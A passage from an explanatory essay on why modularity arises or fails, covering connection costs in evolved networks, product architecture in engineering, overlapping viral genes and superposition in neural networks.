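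Clune and colleagues mention the common view that the best tangled design usually outperforms the best modular one. The retina task can't test this view, because both kinds of network reach 100%, the maximum score. On a task too hard for any network to do perfectly, the connection cost might have lowered performance.

Q was still 0.35 when Clune and colleagues shuffled the positions of the retina's pixels, so the left pixels lying together can't fully explain the result. A cost on the number of connections, regardless of length, also produced modular networks that performed well. Without selection for low cost, the networks became neither sparse nor modular, even when mutations removed connections ten times as often as they added them. On logic tasks built from several XORs, nearly every run with a cost produced separate modules. A review, *The elements of flexibility for task-performing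 systems* (2022), describes a similar result for communication networks on computer chips, where a heavier weight on cost led to more modular designs.

### Whether the clusters mean anything

The connection cost also raised Q on a task with no separable halves. The network had to report whether four of the eight pixels were black, which depends on all eight. Q was lower than on the object task but still clearly higher than without the cost.

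Q can be equally high whether or not such clusters help someone understand the network. One cluster could count the black pixels on the left and another those on the right, and a last neuron could add the counts. A researcher could then study each cluster alone, because it would affect the rest of the network only through one small number. But the clusters could also just be densely connected groups of neurons, each passing on a mixture of signals that can't be interpreted without the other's.

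Part of the rise in Q is unrelated to what a network computes. In *The Evolutionary Origins of Hierarchy*, Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2016) generated 20,000 random networks for each possible number of connections, without evolving them or giving them a task. Those with fewer connections still tended to be more modular. A fairer test would compare an evolved network with random ones that have the same number of connections, as Qm does, or look directly at which functions the network's parts perform.

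Mengistu and colleagues did check whether networks computed specific functions. Their main task had eight binary inputs and a natural solution in three stages, which are an AND of each neighbouring pair, an XOR of each pair of results, and an AND of the two remaining values. For each of these seven operations, they checked whether a neuron, or a group of neurons in one layer, gave the right answer for every combination of inputs. Networks that evolved without a connection cost tended to mix all the inputs in the first layer and contained few of these operations. Networks that evolved with the cost performed about equally well in the end but contained significantly more of them.

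The networks with a cost were also more hierarchical, with small modules feeding into larger ones. This should help an observer, who can work out the small functions first and then how they combine. But the hierarchy score, like Q, is based only on wiring. It measures how much neurons differ in the share of the network they can reach.

In another experiment, Mengistu and colleagues selected for good performance, low connection cost and low modularity all at once. Q fell to about the same level as in networks evolved without a connection cost, but the new networks were still more hierarchical and contained significantly more of the separate operations. A connection cost can apparently separate functions in a way that Q does not measure. All of these tasks were logic problems with built-in stages, though, so the effect may be weaker for tasks without them.

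### Sparse networks, modular tasks and the type of penalty

Friedlander and colleagues' multiplicative mutations thin out a network without any connection cost, even when its task can't be divided. In their two-layer system with *D* inputs and *D* outputs, evolution removed *D*² − *D* links when every input had to affect every output. They prove that this is the most a correct solution can lose. For three inputs and three outputs, the maximum is 6 of the 18 possible links.

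The 12 remaining links don't form separate modules. In a typical solution, the first middle neuron receives one input, the second receives two and the third receives all three. In this model, removing links divided the layers into blocks only when the target had blocks, and the layers' blocks matched the target's.

The type of penalty also matters. In the 2009 model by Kashtan and colleagues, the two links into the first output could have strengths of 1 and 0, the modular choice, or ½ and ½, the mixed one. The table shows the total penalty for each choice under different types of penalty, first when both links are penalized equally and then when the cross-link is penalized twice as much, as it might be if it were longer.

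| Penalty | Modular | Mixed | Modular, dearer cross-link | Mixed, dearer cross-link |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Squared strength | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Strength | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Number of links | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

A penalty on squared strength favours mixing even when the cross-link is penalized twice as heavily as the other link. The total penalty is then smallest when the cross-link carries ⅓ of the strength and the other link carries ⅔. A penalty on plain strength is the same for both designs when the links are penalized equally, and favours the modular design when the cross-link is penalized more. Weight decay penalizes squared strength, so it differs from the penalty that produced modules in Clune and colleagues' experiments, where a weak link was penalized as much as a strong one.

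Trained networks can respond to a distance penalty much as evolved ones do. In *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* (2025), networks became steadily more modular as the penalty grew. But Béna and Goodman point out that two earlier studies of this kind had to combine the connection penalty with another technique before modules appeared.

### Limits on parts and limits on connections

A limit on the number of parts has a different effect. Bullinaria's *Understanding the Emergence of Modularity in Neural Systems* varied both limits on the same task. Each of 81 images showed one of nine patterns in one of nine positions, and the network had to identify both. Neurons in its single hidden layer, the layer between inputs and outputs, could connect to the pattern outputs, the position outputs or both. The number of neurons of each kind evolved under selection for fast learning.

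Bullinaria tried hidden layers of many sizes, from nine neurons, the fewest that can do the task, up to 1,000. At every size, the networks evolved to use their hidden neurons for both questions. A scarcity of neurons can't have caused this, since it happened even in networks with over a hundred times as many as they needed. The experiment can't show whether scarcity increases sharing, because sharing was complete even in the largest networks.

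Limiting connections did change the design. Bullinaria took networks with 72 hidden neurons and capped the fraction of possible connections they could have. As the cap fell to a half, the number of shared neurons fell almost linearly to zero, and it stayed near zero under tighter caps.

The line follows from counting links. With nine outputs for each question, a shared neuron has 18 output links and a dedicated one has nine. If a fraction *s* of the neurons is shared, the network uses (1 + *s*)/2 of the possible output links, which is half of them when no neurons are shared and all of them when every neuron is. The networks could also have met the cap by sharing every neuron and losing links at random, but evolution favored separate neurons. Bullinaria's set-up allowed only these two ways to save links. If each link could have evolved individually, a better shared design might have emerged.

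Networks with fewer connections learned more slowly, and Bullinaria expects that they would evolve back towards full connection if nothing prevented it. In this experiment, modules were the best design only when connections were scarce.

The training method also affected whether modules evolved. Bullinaria first used an older method that barely corrects an output when it is completely wrong. Learning two tasks with the same neurons tends to cause such errors, and networks with no cap on connections evolved separate neurons, which avoid the problem. With a better method, they evolved shared neurons and learned faster. This is some of the clearest support for the idea that harder optimization reduces modularity, because only the better optimizer could exploit sharing. But for one pair of simple classification tasks, separate neurons evolved even with the better method and no cap.

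Modules save more connections as a network grows. Tosh and McNally (2015), in *The relative efficiency of modular and non-modular networks of different size*, compared fully connected networks with networks made of modules, each with eight inputs and four hidden neurons. Using two modules reduces the links between inputs and hidden neurons from 128 to 64, while using twelve reduces them from 4,608 to 384. The small modular networks never did better than the fully connected ones and usually did worse. The large modular networks had a twelfth as many of these links as the fully connected ones but did at least as well in three of four versions of the experiment. Compared with networks that had the same number of links placed at random, modular networks ranged from about equal to much better.

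### One task, two designs

The two limits can favour different designs for the same task. Suppose there are eight lamps, numbered 0 to 7, and exactly one is on at any time. Each lamp has its own output, which should be on only when that lamp is. The signals must pass through a middle layer of neurons, each either on or off.

The separate design gives each lamp its own middle neuron, with one link in and one link out. The shared design encodes the lamp's number in binary with three middle neurons. Lamp 5 is 101, for example, so it turns on the first and third neurons. Each middle neuron takes input from four lamps, which requires 12 links, and each output takes input from all three middle neurons, which requires another 24.

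| | Separate design | Shared design |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Middle neurons | 8 | 3 |
| Links | 16 | 36 |
| Lamps that turn on each middle neuron | 1 | 4 |

A cap of three neurons forces the shared design, while a cost on links alone favours the separate one. If both neurons and links have a cost, the shared design has the lower total cost only when a neuron costs more than four times as much as a link. With 1,024 lamps, the shared design needs 10 middle neurons instead of 1,024, but 15,360 links instead of 2,048, so a neuron must cost more than about 13 times as much as a link for the shared design to have the lower total.

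The shared design is harder to understand from its parts. If the lamps stand for unrelated things, each middle neuron responds to four unrelated things, and no single neuron shows which lamp is on. Disabling one neuron disturbs every output. Without the first neuron, for instance, the network identifies lamps 4 to 7 as lamps 0 to 3.

The shared design works only because one lamp is on at a time. Lamps 1 and 2 together would turn on the same neurons as lamp 3, so the network would give the output for lamp 3. If several lamps were often on at once, a cap of three neurons would make the network fail rather than lead it to share neurons. A limit on parts therefore favors sharing only when functions can use the same parts without too much interference. This may help explain why Béna and Goodman's groups specialized when neurons were scarce. Both digits were always present, so the network had to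 process them at the same time.

Some systems can't use fewer parts by adding connections. In Kashtan and Alon's circuits, every NAND gate has two inputs, so a tangled circuit of ten gates has as many links as a modular one. Ordinary neural networks can use extra connections to make do with fewer neurons. Developers fix the number of neurons in advance, and each neuron can usually connect to every neuron in the next layer. Standard hardware takes as long to multiply by a weight of zero as by any other weight, so removing a single link saves no time. Neurons are therefore limited, while using more links takes almost no extra computation, and these conditions favour the shared design in the lamp example. Developers can discourage links by training a language model to keep most of its weights at zero.

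## Engineering under weight and space limits: parts that do several jobs

In the lamp example, a network could use fewer neurons only by adding links. But an engineer who merges two parts of a machine can often eliminate a connection too, because the parts no longer need a joint between them. Bolts, brackets, shafts and cables have weight and take up room, so a limit on a product's total weight or volume applies to its parts and connections together. Engineers have long argued that such limits lead to parts that do several jobs, though only a handful of products have been measured.

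### Modular and integral designs

Ulrich (1995), in *The role of product architecture in the manufacturing firm*, sets two conditions for a modular design. Each function must have one component of its own, and the interfaces between components must be decoupled, meaning that a useful change to one component doesn't require a change to its neighbour. A design that breaks either condition is integral.

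Ulrich's example is a trailer that has to attach to the car, keep the weather off the cargo, reduce air drag, bear the cargo's weight, provide suspension and pass the load to the road. In the modular version, each function has its own part: a hitch, a box, a fairing, a bed, a set of springs and the wheels. The integral version has a shell in two halves with slots in it. The strip of shell between two slots bends like a leaf spring, and the cargo hangs on straps from two of these strips. The shell therefore keeps off the weather, bears the load and provides suspension. An owner can stiffen the modular trailer's suspension by buying new springs, but stiffening the integral trailer's suspension requires redesigning the shell.

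Ulrich's second condition for modularity concerns how parts connect. If the box grips the edge of the bed in a slot, a thicker bed needs a new box, even though each part still has only one function. Ulrich's two conditions roughly match functional and structural modularity, and what Ulrich calls function sharing is component sharing. Whether a part counts as modular can also depend on the level of detail. A tyre is highly integral inside, but a trailer manufacturer can treat it as a single part that fits a standard rim.

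### Why tight limits favour shared parts

Ulrich calls performance local if it depends on one region of a product, as the brightness of a trailer's tail light does. Fuel consumption is global, because it depends on mass and every component adds mass. Separate parts hurt global performance when they duplicate a property the product already has. A conventional motorcycle has a steel frame to hold its engine and transmission, although their casings are stiff too. Some high-performance motorcycles have no separate frame and use the cast aluminium casing as the structure.

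Designers can also save space by packing parts tightly. The wheel, suspension, brakes and fender of a modern car leave barely enough room for the wheel to move. A small change to the wheel cover affects how the brakes cool and can require substantial changes to the brake disc. Limited space can therefore reduce structural modularity even when no part takes on a second function.

*Physical Limits to Modularity* (Whitney, 2002) makes the stronger claim that parts must share functions under severe weight, space or energy limits, because a machine with one part per function would be too big, too heavy or too wasteful of energy. The main example is the outer case of a car's automatic transmission. It carries the drive load, holds the fluid, dampens noise and keeps many gears, shafts and clutches in position. It is also the base for the output drive shafts and the suspension. Whitney says there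 is no other way to design such a case, but this is an experienced engineer's judgement, and the paper reports no attempt to build an alternative.

Whitney also notes that a part can have several functions for reasons unrelated to weight and space limits. A rotating shaft, for example, transmits a load and stores energy whether or not the designer wants both. A count of functions per part therefore overstates how much sharing the limits cause.

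The blended wing body, an aircraft design that Boeing has studied, takes sharing further. A conventional airliner has wings for lift, a tube for passengers and cargo, and a tail for control. In the blended design, one body does some of all three jobs. Boeing projected that it would burn 32% less fuel per seat than a conventional airliner of the same capacity and range. That figure is for the whole design, which also has a different shape, so we can't tell from it how much of the saving comes from sharing.

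Weight limits don't always favour merging parts. Laufer, Roth and Binz (2020) note in *Mass Distribution as an Approach for Designing Lightweight-Driven Product Architectures* that designers usually prefer integrated parts when they want a light product, but that integration can defeat some of the purposes of saving weight. For example, a lighter, integrated lower chassis can raise a car's centre of gravity and make the car handle worse, so a part's position can matter as much as its weight.

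Laufer and colleagues also planned a lighter version of a mobile machine that produces a high-pressure water jet. To decide which components belonged together, they scored the connections by how much mass they were likely to need. The shaft between the engine and the high-pressure pump scored 4, the maximum, while the cable between the battery and the engine scored only 1. Heavy connections should be short, so components that exchange a lot of torque should sit next to each other. Clune and colleagues got modular networks by using a similar wiring cost. A weight limit can thus favour both merging some parts and forming compact groups with light connections between them, and the balance differs from product to product.

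### Measuring the effect in phones and computers

Hölttä, Suh and de Weck (2005), in *Tradeoff Between Modularity and Performance for Engineered Systems and Products*, tried to measure the effect. They took apart a desk phone and a mobile phone, then a desktop computer and a laptop. They chose a mobile phone from 1998 because it had no extra functions, such as games or a camera, that would spoil the comparison.

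For each product they drew up a matrix with one row and one column per component. A cell contains 1 if the two components have a physical connection or if power or information passes between them, and 0 if not. They then computed the matrix's singular values. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, and the singular values are the strengths of these patterns, ordered from the strongest, σ₁, to the weakest, σ_N, where *N* is the number of components. If a few highly connected components account for most of the connections, a few patterns describe the matrix and the singular values fall off quickly. The singular value modularity index turns this into a score:

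$$SMI=1-\frac{1}{N\,\sigma_1}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}\sigma_i(\sigma_i-\sigma_{i+1})$$

Large drops near the top of the list lower the score. Hölttä and colleagues illustrate it with three idealised systems of seven components:

- If every component connects to every other, the singular values are 6 followed by six 1s. Only the first drop counts, so the sum is 6 × (6 − 1) = 30 and the index is 1 − 30/42, or 0.29.
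- If one hub connects to the other six, there are two singular values of 2.45 and five zeros, and the index is 0.65.
- If the components form a chain, the values decline gradually from 1.85 to 0, and the index is 0.82.

Unlike Q, this index is better at detecting hubs than modules. The paper calls the chain "fully modular", although a chain has no natural clusters. A chain of six components has an index of 0.82, higher than the 0.76 for the two triangles joined by a bridge, the earlier example for Q. Q is higher for the triangles, at 0.36, than for the chain, at 0.30.

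| | Desk phone | Mobile phone | Desktop | Laptop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singular value modularity index | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Functions per component | 4.07 | 4.64 | 4.43 | 6.00 |
| Density of connections between modules | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Filled cells in the matrix | 40 | 32 | 76 | 44 |

Both portable products were more integral on the first three measures. They had fewer connections in total (last row), but many of these involved a single component, which was the upper case in the mobile phone and the motherboard in the laptop. Hölttä and colleagues conclude that the portable products are closer to the hub design than to the fully connected one. A hub that only passes signals along may not make a product much harder to understand, because the parts around it can still make sense separately. But a hub that does several jobs, like the transmission case,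 will be hard to understand or change.

Functions per component is the number of functions divided by the number of components, so it does not directly measure sharing. Ulrich's two trailers each have six functions and six components, so both score exactly 1, although one is modular and the other is not. The ratio also depends on how finely a researcher divides the functions. Taken literally, it gives even the desk phone an average of four functions per component, far from Ulrich's one-to-one rule.

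Two pairs are weak evidence. If portability made no difference and each pair were equally likely to come out either way, both would fit the hypothesis one time in four. The agreement between the measures adds less than it seems to, because they all come from the same four dismantled products. The phones had different manufacturers, and the mobile phone also needed a radio and a battery. The computers differ by only 0.04 on the index, and there is no estimate of how much that difference would change if a second team listed the parts.

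Two papers from 2007 extended the work. In *Degree of modularity in engineering systems and products*, Hölttä-Otto and de Weck (2007) again found that weight and size limits tend to go with integral designs. *Metrics for Assessing Coupling Density and Modularity in Complex Products and Systems* covers 15 products and systems, whose index ranged from 0.05 to 0.95. Random matrices of equal size and density scored between 0.25 and 0.45. All four phones and computers scored far above that range, so by this measure the portable ones lost only a little of their modularity. The paper attributes very high and very low scores to deliberate design. That may be right for products, but selection can also produce networks far from random without a designer.

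### Empty space comes first

A tight limit can also remove waste before it affects how functions are divided. Celona, Embry-Pelrine and Hölttä-Otto (2007), in *Are Modular Products Larger than Integral Products?*, measured how much of a product's volume its components fill. For small products, they pressed modelling clay into the gaps, closed the cover, and measured the volume of clay that stayed inside. They reused the phones and computers and added two pairs of music players.

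| | Share of volume filled | Functions per component |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mobile phone / desk phone | 0.90 / 0.61 | 4.67 / 4.07 |
| Laptop / desktop | 0.90 / 0.18 | 6.00 / 4.43 |
| Walkman / cassette player | 0.63 / 0.33 | 1.85 / 2.22 |
| Portable / standalone CD player | 0.76 / 0.19 | 1.87 / 1.21 |

The portable version was more tightly packed in every pair. The Walkman had fewer functions per component than the larger cassette player, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. Celona and colleagues distrust this ratio, which they think is reliable only when two products have the same number of functions. On a separate measure based on connections, the portable product was more integral in all four pairs, though by only 0.01 for the CD players and 0.02 for the phones.

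Much of the extra size of the larger products was unnecessary. A standalone CD player is wide because it has to stack with other stereo equipment, and four-fifths of it is air. Celona and colleagues conclude that modular products don't have to be larger than integral ones, but their measurements support only the weaker conclusion that the modular products could have been much smaller. Nobody repacked the desktop's separate parts to see whether they would fit into a laptop. The empty space is slack, like the second adder in the networks that Csordás and colleagues studied, and a designer can give it up before merging parts.

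### When sharing costs too much

A precision mirror should carry neither heat nor stress, so it needs to be a separate part. Such mirrors often have to be flat to within a tenth of the wavelength of visible light, or about 50 nanometres. Suppose a designer wants to save the weight of a small heat sink by using the mirror, a piece of borosilicate glass 20 millimetres thick, to carry heat away from a nearby component. This glass expands by about 3.3 millionths per degree, so a spot one degree warmer than its surroundings could become about 66 nanometres thicker, which would leave the mirror too uneven to do its main job.

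Other functions can tolerate more disturbance. A motorcycle's engine casing can carry the rider's weight because flexing slightly does it little harm. A designer facing tight weight and space limits should merge the tolerant functions first and keep the sensitive ones separate, and this seems to be what happens. Ulrich observes that motorcycle designers gave up modularity only where separate parts reduced performance the most, and that the ignition system of a frameless motorcycle can still be quite modular.

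Ulrich agrees that separate parts suit local performance, but mostly for practical reasons. A supplier has refined a standard lamp over years of use, and engineers can test a lamp more easily when it does nothing else. Separate parts are also cheaper to buy and easier to replace, and they let manufacturers sell several versions of a product and let teams work in parallel.

These practical reasons can disappear while the physical ones remain. Disposable pens, razors and single-use cameras are often integral, according to Ulrich, because at very high volumes the cost of material outweighs the other savings. Nobody repairs them either. The practical reasons don't apply to training a neural network, but if two functions inside the network disturb each other, the error rises, so training will tend to reduce the disturbance.

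### A virus with overlapping genes

We can test whether a system needs its shared parts by separating them and seeing whether it still works. Comparing two products can't show this. Jaschke, Lieberman and colleagues (2012) ran such a test on φX174, a small virus that infects the bacterium *E. coli*, in *A fully decompressed synthetic bacteriophage øX174 genome assembled and archived in yeast*.

A cell reads the DNA of a gene three letters at a time, and each triplet specifies one building block of a protein. One stretch of DNA can therefore be a component of two genes if the cell starts reading each gene at a different letter. In the sequence GATGCC, a reading that starts at the first letter gives the triplets GAT and GCC. A reading that starts at the second letter begins with ATG, the usual signal for the start of a gene. Changing the T to an A alters the building block in both readings.

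The virus has 11 genes in 5,386 DNA letters, and 16.8% of its genome codes for more than one of them. Gene E, whose protein bursts the host cell, lies entirely inside gene D, whose protein helps assemble the virus's shell. *Origin, Evolution and Stability of Overlapping Genes in Viruses*, a systematic review, estimates that the overlap increases coding capacity by about 15%. It also describes a model which estimated that the overlap strongly restricts changes to the proteins.

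The virus's genome has to fit inside its shell, and earlier experiments had shown that a genome more than a few percent longer or shorter than the natural one reduces the virus's ability to reproduce. Jaschke and colleagues copied the shared stretches so that every gene had its own, and disabled the start signals left behind in the copies. They could often do this without altering the protein coded by the overlapping gene. In GATGCC, for example, changing the first T to a C turns the start signal ATG into ACG, but GAC specifies the same building block as GAT. The separated genome had 6,302 letters, 17% more than the original, and was too long for the shell. So they cut most of gene F, which codes for the coat protein, and gave the host bacteria a separate copy of the gene.

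The virus was viable. With plenty of the coat protein available, it cleared patches of bacteria averaging 4.1 millimetres across, compared with 4.4 for the natural virus in the same host. Without the host's copy of gene F, it cleared none. The genes evidently don't need to overlap to work, but the separated design fitted in the shell only because the host had taken over making the coat protein. This fits the idea that a space limit produced the overlaps but doesn't prove it, because a virus could also respond to the limit by losing a gene, and earlier studies had found two of the overlapping genes, K and E, to be non-essential.

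Later work found that separating the genes had drawbacks the first tests had missed. Wright, Ruan and colleagues (2020), in *Genome Modularization Reveals Overlapped Gene Topology Is Necessary for Efficient Viral Reproduction*, concluded that the overlaps help the virus reproduce. A thesis, *Molecular characterization of the model bacteriophage ΦX174*, reports that the redesigned virus produced fewer offspring and was less stable in heat, although it burst its hosts at the normal time. The cause is uncertain. According to *A computational model for bacteriophage ϕX174 gene expression*, the redesigned virus also made more of one protein and less of two others. Either the new gene order or accidental changes to the sequences that control the genes could explain this. Separating the genes may have hurt the virus only because it disturbed a finely adjusted system, and further evolution might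 repair the damage.

Something similar happened with a larger virus, T7, which has 57 genes. Researchers knew the functions of only 35 of its 60 proteins. *Rewriting the blueprint of life by synthetic genomics and genome engineering* describes how a team redesigned T7 in 2005 to make it easier to study and manipulate, aiming for clear boundaries and no overlaps. The team rebuilt part of the genome, and the resulting virus was viable but much less fit. When other researchers let the redesigned virus evolve, it recovered almost all of its fitness and lost about 35% of the design changes, Jaschke and colleagues report. Selection undid part of the tidier design, but the virus was nearly as fit as the original with most of the changes still in place.

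A shortage of space can't fully explain overlapping genes. Jaschke and colleagues note that about 30% of genes in bacteria and similar organisms overlap a neighbour, and these organisms don't have to fit their DNA into a rigid shell of fixed size. Biologists have also suggested that overlaps help a cell control two genes together. If so, some overlaps would persist even without a limit on length.

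### Whether neural networks are more like machines or chips

Whitney wrote partly to explain why mechanical engineers couldn't work the way designers of digital chips do, with highly modular systems. About 300 people could design a three-million-part microprocessor in three years, while designing a 10,000-part car took 750 to 1,500 people about four years.

Whitney attributes the difference to power. A chip's signals carry very little power, and only their logical meaning matters. A five-volt chip treats anything from 0 to 0.5 volts as a 0, so small disturbances disappear at the next element. By contrast, a jet engine's rotor has to be balanced to within about 0.01%, or it will explode. Chip elements also pass signals one way and draw almost no power from one another, whereas a turbine and a propeller affect each other. Whitney estimates that making them as independent as two chip elements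 would require a turbine the size of a house and a propeller the size of a small fan.

A chip element behaves in a system as it does alone, so designers can verify it once and use it millions of times. Each element has one logical function and no loads to support or fluids to contain. Interfaces are also easy to standardise, because connector pins are already much larger than their signals require. A mechanical part, by contrast, behaves differently once it is connected to others, which is why engineers test a transmission with a load on it.

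On most of these points neural networks resemble chips. Their activations are numbers, which bear no load and don't heat neighboring parts. When a network processes an input, signals pass from earlier layers to later ones, and the later layers don't affect the earlier ones. A neuron applies the same calculation to the same inputs wherever it is. So the physical reasons for making a transmission case do five jobs don't apply, and physics doesn't prevent a neural network from having a separate part for each function.

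Yet low-power signals don't guarantee modules. Thompson's evolved tone detector ran on an ordinary chip and still depended on cells with no wired path to the output. Commercial chips are modular because their designers follow rules. Designers take verified elements from a library and place them on a grid, which keeps them from using the space as efficiently as they could. Until about 1980, Whitney writes, they could shape each device to fit the space available. They gave this up because designing the elements and the system together would have made complex chips far too slow to develop. The more aggressively designers pack a chip, the less independent its elements become, and the more designers have to check that the elements work correctly together.

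Training a neural network is closer to the older method, because there is no library of verified parts and training shapes the parts and the system at the same time. Networks also lack some of the protection against disturbance that digital chips have. Most activations can take many values, so a small error from one function can pass into the next layer instead of being rounded away. But some common activation functions set negative inputs to zero, which can remove part of the error.

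Artificial neural networks also differ from physical systems in their wiring. *Efficient Physical Embedding of Topologically Complex Information Processing Networks* found modules within modules in a computer chip, the nervous system of a worm and the human brain. The chip and the worm each had four levels of modules, and the brain had two or three, depending on the type of scan. All three have physical wires, which take up space. Within a layer of an artificial network, no two neurons are closer together than any other two, and there is usually no penalty for long connections.

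A neural network is physically like a chip, but it has a fixed number of neurons and lacks the rules that keep chips modular. Whitney's argument about physical weight applies to networks only if scarce neurons take the place of weight. The mirror argument applies more directly. Functions that tolerate some error, or that are rarely active at the same time, should be the first to share neurons, while a function that has to be precise and is often in use should be the most likely to have its own.

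## Superposition: more features than neurons

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates superposition in networks small enough to understand almost completely. It describes a network whose features have overlapping directions as a rough simulation of a larger network in which every feature has its own neuron. The overlap causes interference, which is the error that one feature introduces in another.

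### The toy model

The model compresses a list of features and then tries to recover it. The input **x** contains *n* numbers, one for each feature. Each number is usually zero and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix *W* turns the list into a shorter one, **h** = *W***x**, with only *m* numbers. The network then reconstructs the input as

$$x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx+b)$$

ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and *b* is a list of adjustable constants called biases. Training minimizes the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance *I_i*:

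$$L=\sum_x\sum_i I_i\,(x_i-x'_i)^2$$

The *i*th column of *W*, written *W_i*, is the direction that represents feature *i*. Before the ReLU, the output for that feature is

$$\lVert W_i\rVert^2x_i+\sum_{j\neq i}(W_i\cdot W_j)\,x_j+b_i$$

The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference. Perpendicular directions do not interfere, but *m* dimensions can contain only *m* of them.

Elhage and colleagues trained a network to compress five features of different importance into two dimensions, varying only how often the features were present. When the features were almost always present, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

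Superposition in this model depends on the ReLU. Elhage and colleagues trained a version without it, with 20 features and five dimensions. However rare the features were, this version kept the five most important and dropped the rest. The ReLU helps by setting negative interference to zero. Suppose three features share two dimensions, with their directions 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is present, with value 1, the outputs before the ReLU are 1, −½ and −½. The ReLU changes the last two to zero, so the reconstruction is perfect. But if all three features are present with equal values, their directions cancel and **h** is zero, as it is when no features are present, so the model gives the same output for both inputs.

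In a pentagon, neighbouring directions have a positive overlap of about 0.31. The ReLU doesn't remove the resulting positive interference. A negative bias can cancel it, but also shrinks the correct outputs.

### The smallest case

With two features and one dimension, we can calculate exactly when sharing the dimension is worthwhile. Suppose the features are equally important and independent. Each is present with probability *p*, and when present, its value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

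The shared design gives the features opposite directions, so *W* = [1, −1] and *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂. With zero bias, the outputs are ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) and ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁). If only one feature is present, both outputs are correct. If both are present, the output for the smaller feature is zero, and the output for the larger feature is too low by the smaller feature's value. Both errors equal the smaller value, so the total squared error is twice its square. The square of the smaller of two uniform values averages 1/6, and both features are present with probability *p*², so the expected loss is *p*²/3.

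The alternative is to store one feature perfectly and always guess the mean of the other, *p*/2. The expected loss is then the second feature's variance, *p*/3 − *p*²/4.

| Probability that each feature is present | Loss when sharing | Loss when storing one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 0.213 | 0.107 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.104 |
| 0.1 | 0.0033 | 0.0308 |
| 0.01 | 0.00003 | 0.0033 |

Sharing has a lower loss than dropping a feature whenever *p* is below 4/7. Its loss is about a ninth as large at *p* = 0.1 and about a hundredth as large at *p* = 0.01. Sharing suits rare features because the loss from dropping a feature is roughly proportional to *p*, while the loss from sharing is proportional to *p*².

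The exact threshold depends on the values the features can take and on the alternative to sharing. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory and evidence, works through the same case with features that are either 0 or 1. It compares sharing with storing one feature and guessing zero for the other, which gives a threshold of ½. The threshold also depends on the features' importance. If the second feature has importance *I* and the first has importance 1, sharing in opposite directions beats storing only the first when *p* is below 4*I*/(2 + 5*I*). A feature a tenth as important as its partner should share only if *p* is below 0.16. Elhage and colleagues trained networks across a range of frequencies and importances and found sharp boundaries between dropping the second feature, sharing the dimension, and giving the dimension to the second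 feature alone.

The calculation so far assumes that the features are independent. If they aren't, the probability *q* that both are present can differ from *p*². The loss from using opposite directions is then *q*/3, so two features that never occur together can share a dimension without any loss, however common each one is. The network can also store both features in the *same* direction, as their sum, and output half of the sum for each. The loss is then *p*/3 − *q*/4, so opposite directions are better only when *q*/*p* is below 4/7, meaning that fewer than four in seven inputs with one feature also have the other. A network with too few dimensions has to either drop a feature or make features share a dimension, and which is better depends on how often the features occur together.

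A shared feature can also be harder to detect than to use. In the two-feature model, a linear fit from *h* to either feature explains only half of that feature's variance, however rare the features are. The ReLU recovers nearly all of it when the features are rare. A poor result from a linear test therefore doesn't prove that a feature is missing.

### What later work added

A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features in perpendicular directions, each at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes. Each neuron then responds to both features, but the features don't interfere, and rotating the axes separates them completely. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the features' directions, which must overlap while still allowing some decoder (a rule for reading the features back) to recover each feature accurately.

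Polysemantic neurons can also appear when a network has enough neurons for every feature. Shi and colleagues describe experiments on such networks in which random starting weights sometimes gave several features a head start on the same neuron, and noise or a penalty that favours sparse activity kept them there. A larger layer would therefore not necessarily prevent this sharing.

Later theory also clarified how many features a layer can store. The number of nearly perpendicular directions in a space grows exponentially with its number of dimensions, so a wide layer has room for an enormous number of features, but the limit on how many can be present at once is tighter. Two random directions in *m* dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√*m*. If *k* features are present and all their interference adds up, the error is about *k*/√*m*, so keeping it small requires *m* to grow roughly as *k*².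 Shi and colleagues report that one fixed linear decoder needs nearly quadratic growth to work for every combination of *k* features. A decoder that searches for the smallest set of features consistent with the activations needs *m* to grow only in proportion to *k*, apart from a logarithmic factor. Features can therefore be recoverable in principle even when a linear decoder fails.

The neat shapes in the toy model may not appear in real networks. Elhage and colleagues thought the shapes were probably at least partly specific to their model, and later models with correlated features formed clusters and rings instead. Researchers have found that trained language models represent some quantities along curves and some concepts in several dimensions. Overlap between directions may help explain why loss falls as models get wider.

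### Which features get a dimension of their own

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, worked out which features should share. They define the capacity of a feature as the fraction of a dimension that it occupies:

$$C_i=\frac{(W_i\cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j(W_i\cdot W_j)^2}$$

A feature whose direction is perpendicular to all the others has a capacity of 1. Each feature has a capacity of ½ in a pair of opposite directions, ⅔ in the triangle, and ⅖ in the pentagon. The capacities can't add up to more than the number of dimensions.

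When a network divides a fixed amount of capacity among features, the best allocation is one where a little more capacity would reduce the loss equally for every feature that shares dimensions. A feature gets a whole dimension if extra capacity would reduce the loss by more than this even when the feature already has nearly all of one. It gets nothing if even the first bit of capacity would reduce the loss by less. If each extra bit of capacity reduces the loss by more than the last, features don't share dimensions in the best allocation.

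Scherlis and colleagues solved this exactly for a network that has to compute a weighted sum of the squares of its inputs, with weights *v_i* that represent importance. If the features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected loss is

$$(k-1)\sum_i(\lVert W_i\rVert^2-v_i)^2+2\sum_{i\neq j}(W_i\cdot W_j)^2$$

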